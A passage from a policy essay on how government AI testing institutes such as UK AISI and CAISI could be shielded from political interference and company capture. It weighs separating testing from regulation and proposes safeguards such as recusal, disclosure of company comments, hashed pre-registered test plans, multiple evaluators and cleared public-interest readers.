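Many people object in principle to putting officials beyond a president's control. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026), written for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law group, argues that job protections created officials who could make policy and punish people "with no meaningful check on their power". In Britain, Truss similarly accused the OBR and other unelected bodies of obstructing her elected government.

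Caruso's argument is strongest against bodies that can fine people or ban products, and CAISI can do neither. But its testers still make choices that involve more than science, such as which dangers deserve attention and how much risk justifies a warning. These testers come from a small professional community whose opinions may differ from the public's. A mistaken warning could cost a company billions of dollars, and voters could not remove the person who wrote it.

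Political control makes officials answerable to the public only if the public can find out what they did. The law could protect the testers' findings and their publication while leaving subjects, budgets and decisions to politicians. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) works roughly this way. It estimates the effects of the government's policies, and its founding act forbids it to consider alternative policies. It is also answerable for its mistakes. Its chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned in December 2025 after the office accidentally put its Budget forecast online before the chancellor's speech.

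Governments may sometimes have good reason to block the publication of a finding, and the law can make them do it openly. The Treasury has a reserve power to instruct the Bank of England on interest rates in extreme circumstances, but it must put the order before Parliament. No government has used this power. A similar rule for an AI institute would let ministers or the president stop a report by signing a dated order that gives reasons and goes to the legislature.

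This approach also fits American law better than protecting the director from removal does. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set generally applicable procedures for how agencies do their work. The president would keep his authority over CAISI, including the power to replace its director. In June 2026, Cairncross could still have asked for publication to stop, but somebody with legal authority would have had to sign the order, and Congress could have learned who signed it without relying on anonymous sources.

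## Should testing be kept apart from regulation, and how can dependence on companies be reduced?

Even if a finding is protected from politicians, someone still has to decide who should act on it. UK AISI and CAISI test models but can't order a company to change one, while the EU AI Office both tests and regulates. In November 2026, a committee of British MPs recommended creating a new regulator that could give such orders, with UK AISI remaining a tester. Separating testing from regulation may help companies and testers talk more freely, but it does little to reduce the testers' dependence on the companies, which requires rules on access, staff, disclosure and methods.

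### The case for a tester without powers

Araujo and colleagues argued for separating testing from regulation in 2024, when none of the first three institutes could regulate. They thought an institute could collaborate more easily with companies if it left regulation to other agencies and advised them on the risks. Having no regulatory powers also kept the institutes small. An agency that can ban a product has to hear objections and defend its decisions in court, so it needs more lawyers and procedures. A company also gains less from winning over a tester who can't grant or refuse it anything.

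American aviation provides some evidence that people are franker with an organisation that can't punish them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the following year NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA still runs the scheme and removes names before it passes on what it learns, and the regulator waives some penalties for pilots who report.

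Aviation's practice of removing pilots' names from reports of mistakes would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Removing a name usually hides who made the mistake because there are so many flights. But frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so a description of a fault in a model's training could identify the company even without its name.

Fear of stricter enforcement can also lead companies to cooperate, and it may have helped the first institutes get access. If so, a friendly tester will get better access when there is also a regulator, which is an argument for having two bodies rather than a tester alone.

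### The case for combining them

Araujo and colleagues conceded that one agency with both expertise and power could write rules that were technically sounder and better suited to the industry's needs. For example, a tester who has spent a month breaking a model's safeguards knows which ones are worth requiring. Outside experts might also find it easier to contribute to a single agency.

Britain already combines testing and regulation for some medicines. A government laboratory that tests vaccine batches before doctors can use them has been part of the medicines regulator since 2013, so the scientists who find a bad batch work for the body that can block it. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines and said no developed country would do without a medicines regulator, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest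 hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The comparison is imperfect because vaccine batches have to meet agreed standards, while experts still disagree about which AI test scores indicate danger.

The worst result of separating testing from regulation is a correct warning that nobody acts on, like the US National Transportation Safety Board's advice about the DC-10's cargo door. The Ada Lovelace Institute sees a similar gap in Britain, where it considers UK AISI's technical ability world-class but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm.

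### What the Commons committee proposed

The committee that examines Britain's business and science department, with members from three parties, opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026. It first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and asked how they worked with UK AISI, whose representatives appeared last, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

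The companies told MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the evidence showed that the companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) praises UK AISI's work but identifies ten gaps in the law around it, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when UK AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

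The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a clear division of work. Suppose a company develops a model that might help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

| Body | Role | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers, answerable to Parliament | Decide which risks society should accept | Set the level of help that is unacceptable |
| UK AISI | Provides technical evidence | Measures how much the model helps |
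| New regulator | Enforces the limits | Delays the release until the company fixes the problem |

The regulator could also require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and suspend a service already in use. These powers would apply during development, when the EU's powers are least certain.

The division of roles has a weakness if ministers can choose the limit after seeing the result. A minister who wanted the company to invest could then raise the limit just enough for the model to pass. Parliament could prevent this by requiring ministers to publish limits before testing starts and to explain any change.

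The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a single AI regulator in September. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, its chair, Alex Sobel, says the regulator should set policy as well as enforce it. That would let an unelected body make some of the choices that the business committee reserves for ministers.

The government conventionally replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027. Its earlier statements suggest some reluctance. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government preferred to regulate most AI at "the point of use". He described UK AISI's role as building an evidence base about the risks.

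Prime Minister Andy Burnham's position in late November was closer to the committee's. According to 10 Downing Street, he wants international agreement on four principles, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But he offered companies UK AISI's help with evaluations, which they can decline.

### What the institute would tell the regulator

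Keeping testing apart from regulation can make companies more candid, but only if testers keep some of what they are told confidential. Testers must still pass serious findings to someone who can act, or the separation can't make the public safer. Araujo and colleagues raised a similar problem when they asked how information would flow between countries if one institute only did research and another sat inside a regulator. A separate tester and regulator within Britain would face this problem every week.

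| What UK AISI passes on | Likely effect on companies | Likely effect on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | They treat the tester as a regulator | The regulator can act on any problem |
| Results above a published limit, and any refusal of access | They know in advance what will stay private | Serious problems reach the regulator |
| Only what the company agrees to | They may speak most freely | A company can keep a serious problem from the regulator |

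Passing the most serious results to the regulator seems the best compromise, provided that the regulator has to respond. American law requires the secretary of transportation to answer each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation in writing within 90 days and to explain any rejection. A company could release an AI model long before then, so the regulator might instead get ten working days, with the release on hold until it answers.

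With those conditions, the committee's design looks better for Britain than a merger. UK AISI already has working relationships with the companies, and a merger would put those relationships at risk while new managers wrote enforcement procedures. Without a duty to respond, separation would leave the institute's findings with about as little effect as they have now.

Separation wouldn't protect UK AISI from political interference, because it would still belong to a ministry. It would also give companies a second target, since they could lobby the regulator or try to get ministers to set a higher limit even if the testing was done honestly.

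### Two bodies and one pool of experts

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri treat recruiting talented technical staff into government, despite offering lower pay than companies do, as one of UK AISI's main achievements. A new regulator would need some of the same people. If it hired ten specialists from UK AISI, the institute would lose up to a tenth of its technical staff, and the regulator would probably want the most experienced.

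Existing regulators have warned about spreading resources thinly. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, Computer Weekly reports. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a cut of 35 per cent. The regulators who gave evidence would rather have a body that coordinates their work than one powerful AI regulator.

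They had an interest in that answer, since a new regulator could compete with them for money. They were also discussing harms such as discrimination, which they can usually address once a system is in use. None of the three at the hearing can refuse approval to a new AI product, so better coordination wouldn't let them stop a dangerous model before release.

The regulator could limit competition for experts by keeping its technical team small and commissioning its tests from UK AISI. Most of its other work, such as checking documents, hearing appeals and imposing fines, requires lawyers and investigators. But a small technical team would have trouble noticing a mistake by UK AISI, so the regulator should sometimes commission a test from somebody else. The two bodies could also lend each other staff, as long as nobody who tested a model helped decide whether to ban it.

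### A legal right of access

If the law granted a right to "access" without defining it, a company could comply by providing the public version of a model the day before release. The law would need to cover the kinds of access UK AISI already asks for, allow enough time for testing, and set a penalty large enough to deter a company that earns billions.

It might be better for the regulator to hold this right and use it on UK AISI's behalf. A company that objected would then be in a legal dispute with the regulator, while its engineers kept working with the testers. This would reduce the chance, in the earlier calculation about withdrawn access, that the institute loses access because of a candid report. The company could still be slow or unhelpful.

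British law has limited reach over AI developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China. These developers could avoid a British access rule by not selling a model in Britain.

An institute can also depend less on companies by doing more work that doesn't need their permission. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, because its developer has published the numerical values that make it work. The committee says Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are cheap to adopt and hard to control afterwards. Testing them would protect the public and give UK AISI useful work if an American company refused it access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly argue that UK AISI should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. But testing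 open-weight models would not cover the most capable closed models, which currently pose some of the greatest risks.

### Staff who move to and from companies

The usual remedy for staff movement is a waiting period, during which a former official can't work for a company she oversaw. Whether it is needed depends on how job prospects affect behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. Patent examiners were more generous to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those heading for private law firms generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skills. Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the commission showed some signs of leniency.

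A waiting period could also be very expensive for testers. Suppose a tester earns $150,000 a year and leaves after two years. A developer would then pay her $450,000 a year, while her best job elsewhere pays $200,000. A one-year ban on working for developers would cost her $250,000, or $125,000 for each year she worked at the institute. Many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms.

The institute could pay testers who leave to wait before joining a developer. If it had thirty testers and fifteen left every year, paying each leaver a full year's salary would cost $2.25 million, half its payroll of $4.5 million. If it paid only those with an offer from a developer, and there were five of them, it would cost $750,000.

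Recusal, which means keeping staff out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest, is cheaper still. New staff could sell any shares in AI companies before starting and avoid testing their former employer's models for two years. A tester who began job talks with a developer would tell her manager and stop working on that developer's models. US criminal law already generally bars officials from work that affects their own financial interests.

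Recusal is harder in a very small team. If an institute has three biology specialists and two came from Anthropic, only one can work on Anthropic's models. The institute could let the other two answer technical questions while someone else designs the test and writes the conclusions.

### Disclosure of access, meetings and money

A public record of the points at which a company could affect a result would be more useful than a list of every meeting, which would be long and dull because UK AISI's staff talk to companies' engineers constantly. The record would cover the terms of access, any refusal, and every change a company requested to a draft report, with the institute's response.

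The US Government Accountability Office sends a draft of its report to the agency it has audited and usually prints the agency's comments in the final version, along with its own reply. An AI institute could do the same with the companies whose models it tests, removing any details that would help an attacker. A company would think harder before asking for softer wording if readers could see the request.

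Governments have been reluctant to disclose even which companies give them access to models. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. Secrecy may encourage a nervous company to cooperate, but it also allows a company to refuse without harming its reputation. Such disclosures are possible, since UK AISI's director told a parliamentary committee in September that his staff hadn't received Mythos 5.1.

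Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosing in a report that a tester owns shares in the developer is therefore a poor substitute for removing her from the test.

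### Registering methods before the results

Medical research shows why testers should commit to a method in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of those published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. After researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 trials reported a significant benefit on it. Other things changed over the same period, including which treatments were left to test, but researchers clearly had more freedom before registration to emphasise whichever results were favourable.

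Registering a study's plan in advance works only if someone checks the published report against it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 needed correcting because researchers had left out planned measures or added new ones without saying so.

UK AISI already registers its plans internally, but outsiders can't check them because its methods are confidential. A cryptographic hash would solve part of this problem. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single word produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. The institute would:

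1. finish the plan, add some random characters so that nobody can guess its contents, and calculate the hash
2. publish the hash before testing begins
3. show the plan to an auditor later, or publish it once the test is out of use, so that others can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the plan

A hash can't show that the original plan was good. The institute could also register several plans and reveal only the most convenient one, so it would have to number them and account for each.

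A law could require AI companies to give notice of their own tests before starting them. Since 2021 the EU has required companies to notify its food safety authority of studies they commission for a product's approval before those studies start. This makes an unfavourable study harder to hide. AI developers run so many small tests that the rule would have to cover only those they use to support safety claims.

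### Several evaluators for one model

A second evaluator makes it harder for a company to suppress a finding, because the company would have to persuade both evaluators. It also spreads the risk of retaliation, since a company can't easily cut off every evaluator that reports the same danger.

The benefit depends on how different the evaluators are. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular danger. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose they share test questions and software, and this causes both to miss it 20 per cent of the time. Each would then miss it in an eighth of the remaining cases, and the chance that both miss it would be

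*0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21*

The second evaluation would cost as much as before and reduce the risk by less than a third. Evaluators should therefore build some of their tests separately and write down their results before comparing them. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, so shared testing is practical when governments allow it. An institute short of staff could repeat only one evaluation in ten, chosen at random after the first evaluation was finished.

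### Letting public-interest groups see what the tester sees

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious safeguard in *Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment* (1991). They started from a dilemma in enforcement. A company can obey the spirit of a rule or evade it, and a regulator can be flexible or punish every breach. If neither trusts the other, the company evades, the regulator punishes, and both do badly. If they deal with each other repeatedly, both can do better, with the company complying and the regulator being flexible. But the same long relationship makes it easier for the regulator to overlook evasion.

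Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to add a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, with three rights:

- to see all the information the regulator has
- to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator

The group can then punish a regulator that goes easy on a company. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place, to stop it from being captured as well. They also recognised that an overzealous group could wreck useful cooperation by demanding punishment every time.

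Full tripartism, in which public interest groups see everything the regulator sees and can enforce its rules in court, wouldn't work for an AI safety institute. A report on how a model helps someone make a biological weapon becomes more dangerous as more people read it, and companies would share less if their critics could read everything. Voluntary testing also has no rules for these groups to enforce.

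A limited version could work, in which two or three people chosen by consumer, civil liberties or safety groups get security clearance and read the full reports. They would publish only an opinion on whether the public summary was fair and whether the institute had a good reason for changing it. Britain already has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who reads secret material and reports publicly on how the government uses its powers.

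The government would control the security clearances, so it could exclude its strongest critics. The public would also have to trust readers who couldn't explain their reasons. If the government refused clearance to the group's first choice, the group should be able to name someone else and announce the refusal. Readers should serve short terms and take no money from AI developers.

### What an institute could start without a law

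| Safeguard | Possible now | Needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Detailed written agreements; more tests of open-weight models | A duty to provide models, with fines |
| Staff | Recusal, sale of shares, waiting periods in contracts | Legal penalties for breaking a waiting period |
| Disclosure | A record of companies' comments; refusals, if agreements allow it | A duty to publish that overrides ministers and confidentiality agreements |
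| Registered methods | Hashes of the institute's own plans | Registration of companies' tests |
| Several evaluators | Repeat tests with willing partners | Access for an evaluator the company didn't choose |
| Public-interest readers | Invited readers with security clearance | A right to information and to go to court |

A team of twelve should probably start with hashes, recusal and a record of companies' comments. These would take a few hours per evaluation, whereas a full repeat test could take more than a person-year. Written agreements should come next, because it is easier to settle who controls a report before anyone knows what it will contain.

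CAISI could adopt recusal rules and register its plans internally while publication is halted. It would probably need White House officials' approval to publish a company's comments or a list of refusals. UK AISI could do more, but a minister could cancel any of these voluntary rules as easily as the institute adopted them.
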